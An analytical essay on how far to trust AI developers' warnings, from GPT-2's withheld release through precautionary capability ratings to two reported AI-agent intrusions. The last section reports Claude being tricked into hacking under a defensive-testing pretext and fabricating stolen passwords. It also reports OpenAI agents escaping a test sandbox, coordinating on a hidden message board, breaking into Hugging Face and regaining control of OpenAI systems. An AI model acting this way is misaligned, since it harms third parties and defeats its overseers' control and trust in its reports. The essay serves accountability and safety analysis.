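OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI withheld the full model, its training code and its training data, but released a technical paper, a model 8% of the size and the code for generating text with it.

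OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement, but it became the usual summary. Sophos, a security company, used it in November 2019, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quoted it in 2026 as OpenAI's own declaration. The summary has some basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model for fear of misuse, but it makes OpenAI's judgement sound more confident than it was.

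Outsiders could check part of the capability claim immediately. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the lab had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each showcased text took. He thought this met the field's usual standard, though he also wanted to know how many different prompts the researchers had tried. OpenAI gave much less evidence of danger. It listed possible misuses but reported no test of whether a propagandist would do better with the model than without it.

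### Staged release

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which means publishing larger and larger versions of a model so that people can study the effects of each before the next one comes out.

| 2019 | Parameters released | Share of full size | Other evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and raw samples |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Text from all four sizes; first analysis of how to detect it |
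| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report with partners' early results |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Detection program; notes on the model's biases |

From May it also gave selected research partners the versions it had not yet published.

Staged release gains time only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model. The day after the announcement, Howard estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that a copy would cost about $50,000 in computing, or perhaps $100,000 allowing for mistakes, and take at least a couple of months. His estimate was about right. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, built with roughly $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. That month, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated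 GPT-2.

Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their text generator, Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its model. But the arrangement depended on every developer cooperating voluntarily. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, argues that such restrictions have an insecure footing in the existing scientific field. Restricted models can also leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer first offered access through a hosted service. Somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

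Another weakness is that the developer chooses who sees the model early. Reviewers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access.

### What the studies found

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed articles generated by GPT-2. A person had selected some of the better outputs, as a propagandist would. In one group, 72% of readers judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

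In November, OpenAI used further Cornell results to justify releasing the full model. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the three largest versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the full model added only 0.19 to the version released in August. That is a fair argument for the final release, but the August release had itself added 0.65. The scores also don't measure how much the model adds to what people can already do, since people can write credible falsehoods without it. OpenAI had warned of the model producing them cheaply and on a huge scale.

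Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the copies generated propaganda for each ideology. Extremists could have done the same, but the experiment didn't show that any had, or that machine-written propaganda would win them more followers.

OpenAI also built a program that detected about 95% of the full model's output, but considered that rate too low for the program to be used alone. To see why, suppose 10,000 of a million articles come from GPT-2, and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing. It would flag 9,500 GPT-2 articles and 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged articles would be from GPT-2. If the detector were 99.9% accurate on both kinds of article, that share would be 91%.

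OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had seen no instances of it, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. By then, the 774-million-parameter version and the Brown copy had been public for less than three months.

Better evidence came later, when anyone could download the full model and no major disinformation campaign based on it came to light. OpenAI's delay does little to explain this. It might have prevented harm during the nine months it lasted, but it could not have stopped people from misusing the model afterwards, and detection was too weak to have deterred them. GPT-2 itself was probably never very dangerous. The broader concern about language models held up better. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its later models, though it did not think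 this had gained them much of an audience.

### Objections and OpenAI's reply

Many academics complained in February 2019 that GPT-2 was technically nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity. Lowe and Howard accepted that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, but they thought the announcement mattered because it showed what a larger version could do.

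The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity was harder to answer. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quotes Matt Gardner, a language researcher, who complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. Giving journalists access first was an odd choice if OpenAI wanted experts to assess the danger. Lowe added that OpenAI, as a non-profit, could expect more coverage to bring more donations. He admitted that outsiders had no way of knowing whether influence and money were its main motive. He believed OpenAI because he knew many of the people involved, but most outsiders didn't have that reason to trust it.

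Other critics thought that withholding the model hurt defenders more than attackers. Cohen argued that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying the text they generate. Howard observed that a cost of about $100,000 would exclude small organizations but not a foreign government, which he thought was the most likely abuser. But he compared sudden release to revealing a software flaw before anyone can prepare for it, and he remained undecided.

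Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision to withhold GPT-2 as practice. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he said that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and would have to create some if none existed. On this view, it hardly matters whether GPT-2 was dangerous. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, partly agreed. She told the magazine that staged release achieved little for a model that others could easily copy, but might set a useful precedent.

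This defence doesn't match the reason OpenAI gave for withholding the model, which was the danger of misuse. People who act on a warning of danger, and later hear that doing so was good practice, may be slower to act on the next warning. OpenAI could have said that GPT-2 was probably harmless and that it wanted to rehearse for a harmful model. That would have damaged its credibility less, though fewer people might have taken part.

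### Hindsight

OpenAI and the people behind the decision have since disagreed about it. In March 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution". The company explained that it had once expected AI to become transformative in a sudden jump, so it made sense to practise caution on weak systems, but that it now expected gradual progress, in which developers learn by releasing systems and watching how people use them. OpenAI seems to have softened the text, because Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version that called the caution "disproportionate".

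Miles Brundage, who had helped make the decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected strongly. He replied that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that releasing the model in steps was an early form of the gradual approach OpenAI now favoured (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Brundage conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine in hindsight, but did not think it would have been responsible given what OpenAI knew at the time. He feared that the company was now treating concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

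He was right that the outcome alone can't show whether a decision was sensible, but that defence would be stronger if OpenAI had published its risk estimate in 2019.

Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, was more self-critical in his own 2024 retrospective. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing AI forecasters to investors who are right about what will happen but unlikely to get the timing right. Willison noted that anyone could by then train a GPT-2-class model for around $20. In an excerpt in *GPT2, Five Years On*, Clark also concluded that advocating a few policies that would be good in any future was better than betting on a confident prediction of one particular risk.

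### What GPT-2 implies about later warnings

The GPT-2 case returned to public debate in April 2026, when Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, no major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accused Anthropic of repeating an old routine and pointed out that Clark and Dario and Daniela Amodei, all now at Anthropic, had co-written OpenAI's 2019 announcement.

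A false alarm makes a speaker's next warning less credible, but the strength of the new model can matter far more. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be careful, issuing warnings for 10% of harmless models, or alarmist, issuing them for 50%. Either type would warn about 90% of dangerous models. After one false alarm, the speaker is five times as likely to be alarmist as careful. If the listener initially gives the next model a 5% chance of being dangerous, a new warning raises that to 10%, compared with 14% if there had been no false alarm. If the next model is so much stronger that the listener starts at 50%, the warning raises that to 68%, compared with 75%.

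An assessment of a speaker's credibility should also count the models released without a warning. If a speaker raises one false alarm and releases nine other harmless models without a warning, the speaker is about 40 times as likely to be careful as alarmist. The real record is less clear-cut, because developers attached milder warnings to many of the models they released after 2019.

Listeners should judge a claim mainly by the speaker's record when they have little else to go on, as when the same people make the same kind of claim about a slightly better model and withhold the evidence. Merely saying that the new model is far stronger doesn't make the record less relevant, because listeners doubt that too. The record should matter much less once outsiders have independent evidence, such as confirmed flaws that the model has found in widely used software. The Decoder cited such evidence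 to distinguish Mythos from GPT-2. It also quoted Willison, who thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but expected the caution to be justified this time.

OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do, as the released model confirmed, but it overestimated how much harm people would do with it. OpenAI later reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse of its commercial models often took "different forms than we feared most". These errors are a reason to doubt developers' forecasts about misuse, but a poor reason to doubt their reports of what a model did in a test.

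In the Hacker News discussion *GPT-2* (AbuAssar, 2026), the user minimaxir drew the opposite lesson from the comparison, arguing that caution had been fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what convincing machine-written text would do to society. By 2026 people understood these effects better, so minimaxir considered the declaration about Mythos a marketing gimmick. But people can infer little about a model that can break into computers from years of experience with machine-written text.

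### Whether "we are not sure" can be a false alarm

OpenAI's defenders can say that the company claimed only to be unsure whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to justify withholding it. That is a precautionary claim, so the absence of harm can't refute it.

Yet OpenAI also withheld the model, which implies that it thought the danger likely enough to justify a delay. Outsiders can test that judgement over many cases. If a developer restricts models only when it sees at least a 20% chance of serious harm, and the risks are independent, ten harmless models in a row would be unremarkable, with a probability of up to 11%. Twenty in a row would have a probability of at most about 1%, which would be good evidence that the developer was overestimating the danger. The test works only if the developer states the chance it has in mind and outsiders can later find out whether each model was dangerous.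 A developer that says only "we are not sure" about every model will never be wrong, but listeners will learn nothing from it.

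## Safeguards adopted because danger could not be ruled out

By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had both adopted formal procedures for cases where they were unsure whether a model was dangerous. Each had published a policy listing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities would need. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates models "High" or "Critical" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had to move to a stricter level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

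### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, the first time it had used this stricter level for a model. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the ordinary ASL-2. Anthropic was concerned that Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the extra protection. The safeguards included programs that block weapons-related answers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove them if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold.

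Anthropic published Opus 4's scores on several biology tests and the result of a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who used Opus 4 averaged 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. But a good written plan is still far from a working weapon, and Anthropic kept much of the test material private. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers cannot tell whether one test of 33 questions about biological weapons asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning.

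Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, the rating for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had been on the verge of High, and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

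The published results were mixed. When asked to find errors in laboratory protocols, the model scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, it scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among such experts. It correctly answered four of ten very hard literature-search questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. It failed the 15 hard virology questions, as o3 usually had. Seven outside experts thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back months.

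Press reports left out much of this uncertainty. Fortune (2025) wrote that the rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was more accurate, describing a risk that OpenAI believed existed and had chosen to treat with caution. When GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI gave it the same rating in almost the same words.

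### GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has a clearer procedure for its cyber ratings. A model counts as High if it removes the obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI set pass marks on three tests, which cover hacking contests, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that fails any of them is below the threshold, but one that passes them all may or may not have reached it.

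GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, where one success in 16 attempts counted as completing an attack. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had completed eight. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because its performance was not consistent enough, but the two models scored almost the same on the web-application test, which measures consistency: 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. If both models tried the same 34 challenges three times each, the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance.

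OpenAI also published evidence against a High rating. Irregular, an outside security company, tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of the challenges in that set. OpenAI withheld its full internal report on the safeguards, partly because the details might help attackers. It repeated that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, dropped that qualification, as journalists also did, when he wrote on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

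The threshold for Critical is much higher. A model must be able, without human help, either to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for an unreleased model, Astra. It cited internal tests and expert assessments but published no scores. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

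On 1 September, OpenAI replaced this with a firm claim that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described several kinds of evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

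This is far better evidence than OpenAI gave in August, but it doesn't fully establish the claim, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described successful attacks on only a few programs. It did not name the browser or the operating system, which is reasonable until their maintainers have fixed the flaws. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

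Outsiders learned little about Astra from the August warning, but OpenAI settled the question within 25 days. It never similarly resolved the question about biology, and in February 2026, seven months after releasing ChatGPT agent, it was still "treating" its new models as High in biology.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Whether a developer can rule out a danger depends on its tests as well as on the model. Suppose that 10% of models at a given stage are dangerous, and a developer will rule out the danger only if its probability is below 1%. The developer's test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. If the test catches 95% of dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, so the developer can rule it out. If the test catches only half of them, a model that passes still has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. A developer with the weaker test would have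 to say "we cannot rule it out" about every model, including the harmless ones.

As with GPT-2, an absence of harm doesn't refute the claim. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* noted in October 2026 that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. One would expect this whether the danger were imaginary or real but still uncommon.

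Outsiders also learn little from a rating that a developer gives to every new flagship model. The rating may be honest, since a new model usually keeps the abilities of the old one. They learn more from exceptions. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 and OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, which showed that both companies were willing to withhold the higher rating.

### Making the claim checkable

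Outsiders can assess a precautionary claim if the developer says beforehand which results would confirm or exclude the danger, shows that its test can detect the relevant ability, and reports how human experts do on the same test.

An easier test format can hide a model's improvement. In OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3, that model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, so the newer model seemed no better. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format in which the model had to pick out every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

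To interpret expert scores, readers need to know who took the test and in what format. In July 2025, OpenAI reported an average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions. In February 2026, it compared models with a median expert score of 22.1% on a test it described in the same way. A model scoring 30% would be below the average in the first report but above the median in the second.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned such requirements into a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It has 28 criteria. Among other things, a report should include:

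- the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability;
- an example question and answer;
- the exact model tested, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to get its best performance;
- the number of test runs and the uncertainty in the scores;
- the experts used for comparison, and how they were recruited;
- what evidence would show the developer's conclusion to be wrong, and whether the developer recorded this in advance.

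STREAM also covers details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer should show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The public still has to take the claim on trust, but it no longer relies on the company alone.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three came out before the standard did. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so the companies could have improved their reports considerably by copying one another.

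The STREAM standard covers only reporting, so a report could satisfy it and still describe a poor test. The standard's first version also leaves out expert probing and trials with human participants, and those trials come closest to measuring uplift.

### A randomized trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, held near Boston between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and later GPT-5. The developers' filters for dangerous requests were off.

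The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome was how many completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.

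| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the result for growing cells came close. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%.

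Sceptics can fairly cite the trial as evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn an ordinary student into a competent virologist. But because so few people finished, the trial was too small to rule out a considerable benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

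The result also cannot show whether the developers were right to be cautious, because "meaningfully help a novice" has no numerical threshold. People could reasonably disagree about whether a 1.4-fold increase is meaningful for a weapon that might kill thousands. The participants also differed from the people the developers worry about. Four in ten of the participants who used AI never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and a determined attacker might try harder or have better training. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial provided.

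The trial is an even weaker guide to the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and the research institute RAND later examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The novices were therefore hindered by bad advice as well as by their lack of practical skill, and a model that made fewer mistakes might have helped them more.

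### Biology thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic's public statements about biology have become firmer since Opus 4. In the registration statement for its stock-market flotation, filed on 26 October 2026, it wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully assist people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the passage. Such filings are poor evidence of danger because investors can sue a company for hiding a risk, which gives its lawyers good reason to include doubtful ones.

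In September Anthropic had also said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. If the account is right, it is evidence that people with relevant training were using the models for worrying work, but it doesn't show how much the models helped them.

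Attention has also moved from novices copying known methods to the creation of new weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. A company may need to revise a threshold as it learns more, but it should also report results against the old version so that readers can tell whether the model or the standard has changed.

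The GPT-6.2 system card, published in November, includes new tests of whether a model can do original research. In one, called Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, according to OpenAI's description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have memorized the answers. But the test is small. If each result counted as one right-or-wrong question, a model with a true accuracy of 70% could easily score anywhere between 50% and 90%. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

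### Precaution and proof

Critics of precautionary ratings make a good argument that a developer that says it cannot rule out a danger gets publicity and credit for acting responsibly, with no risk of being proved wrong. The safeguards also inconvenience honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems.

The developers can reply that if they waited for proof of danger, the safeguards would come too late. Conclusive proof that a model helps novices make a biological weapon would require either an attack or an experiment that nobody could ethically run. Even the trial with a harmless virus took eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended, when the companies had already released newer models. A company also cannot recall a model once someone has stolen it. Safeguards take time to build,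 and Anthropic said that adopting ASL-3 early let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

This reply justifies safeguards that a developer puts on its own product and can later remove. It gives much less support for restricting other companies on the grounds that "we cannot rule it out", because the burden is then larger and falls on people who haven't seen the tests.

It also leaves open whether the safeguards work. A developer that releases a model it considers possibly dangerous is giving an assurance that its protections are good enough. After the release of ChatGPT agent, the post *ChatGPT Agent* complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls its own framework required for its High capability level, and that even if it had, the statement would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

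OpenAI gave outsiders a little more evidence about Astra. It reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If each attempt were independent and there were no other safeguards, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on further layers of monitoring to stop such an attacker, so outsiders also need to know how often those layers fail.

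## Two reported attacks by AI agents: the 2025 espionage campaign and the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Developers have also reported attacks that AI agents carried out on real organizations. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions on a computer. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese spies had used its model Claude to run a hacking campaign, but outsiders had little evidence besides Anthropic's own account. Eight months later, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators all published evidence about the break-in.

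### GTG-1002

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and described it on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It labelled the attackers GTG-1002 and had "high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers tricked Claude into believing that it was doing defensive security testing. They tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded with a handful.

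Anthropic claimed that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. If an operation took 1,000 steps and people performed 100 of them, Claude's share would be 90%, even if those 100 steps included choosing the targets and deciding what to steal.

Anthropic first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. It also admitted that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, an Ars Technica article, quotes this admission. The admission counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, since a company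 that only wanted to advertise its model would have left it out.

Security researchers objected mainly to the absence of indicators of compromise, which are traces an intruder leaves, such as the internet addresses an attack came from, the accounts the attacker used or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. A bank with a list of these can search its own records for signs of the same intruder. A match is also independent evidence for the original report. When the American security company Mandiant accused a Chinese army unit of espionage in 2013, it released more than 3,000 indicators.

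Anthropic's report had none. According to CyberScoop, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont added that it described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools could detect. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and another researcher, quoted by BleepingComputer, called it "marketing guff". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, shared the concern about transparency but gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks.

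Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. This is a reasonable way to protect likely targets. Intruders can also learn from a published list which of their traces investigators have found. But people outside those agreements couldn't use the indicators to check Anthropic's account.

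A stronger defense of Anthropic is that indicators of compromise could not have proved its main claim, that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. A victim's records might show an attacker working faster than a person could, but ordinary automated tools do that too. Only the logs of Claude's sessions could show how much of the work Claude did, and Anthropic held those logs. They probably contained stolen data and working attack instructions, so Anthropic had good reason not to publish them. It could still have let an outside investigator read them and report whether they supported the figure.

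The attribution to China had even less public support. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the finding. An AI company can see its users' accounts and everything they type. This may be good evidence, but a skilled spy can fake some of it.

The 2026 Hugging Face break-in gave Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign some indirect support by showing that AI agents could run a complex intrusion with no human direction. But those agents used much stronger models, and their success doesn't confirm how much Claude did in September 2025.

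American politicians responded long before that. After the announcement, Senator Chris Murphy demanded that Congress make AI regulation a national priority at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Neither man could examine the logs, so they were disagreeing about Anthropic's motives. Within two weeks, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the campaign. Logan Graham, who led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, appeared at the hearing on 17 December.

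### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. It described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company did not then know which model was responsible. Outsiders could not yet check the claim that an AI agent system drove the attack any better than they could check Anthropic's claim.

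The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had touched its data. It did not yet suspect its own agents. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had escaped from a hacking test called ExploitGym. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. OpenAI later reported that Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the account the agents had used on the outside service. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

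The two companies had in effect matched indicators of compromise, since each had found the same credentials and the same account in its own investigation. That would be very unlikely if the incidents were unrelated. They did this privately, which supports Klein's view that indicators can be useful without being public. The public had good reason to believe the incidents were connected because two companies with different interests confirmed it. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic had named none of the targets, so there was no second party to ask for confirmation.

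OpenAI's admission was also believable because it exposed the company to lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. OpenAI deserves a little less credit for volunteering the information, because Hugging Face already had traces pointing to the company and might have identified it anyway.

In late July Hugging Face published more evidence, a technical timeline that reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs. The programmer Simon Willison called it "extremely detailed" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). He also noted that JFrog, which makes the software the agents had escaped through, had credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws in it. JFrog's public release notes list these flaws.

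The companies corrected their accounts as they learned more. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes an edit that replaced a strong statement about stolen answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections to the test. OpenAI said that its forthcoming model Astra was not involved. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI added that another model in the Astra family had regained control of some of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure if the companies disclose and date them.

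### What OpenAI had missed

The technical report includes many details that reflect badly on OpenAI. In May, during training, agents began leaving each other notes on an internal software service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the service. It repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests two days later. On 8 July agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

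OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with this admission. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned about the 27 June alert if the company had not disclosed it, so its inclusion makes the rest of the timeline more credible, though it doesn't prove that the timeline is complete. OpenAI wrote that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike had helped validate its key findings, but readers have only OpenAI's description of that work.

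### What METR and Redwood Research could see

On the same day, three outside investigators published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and later reviewed Anthropic's work from the inside. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

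The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. They received the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' actions and written reasoning. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of computing. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

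OpenAI also limited the questions the investigation could address. On 28 July METR published a list of topics that an independent investigation of such an incident should cover. Its agreement with OpenAI the next day left out three of them: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement covered only events up to 13 July, so the investigators could not examine the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

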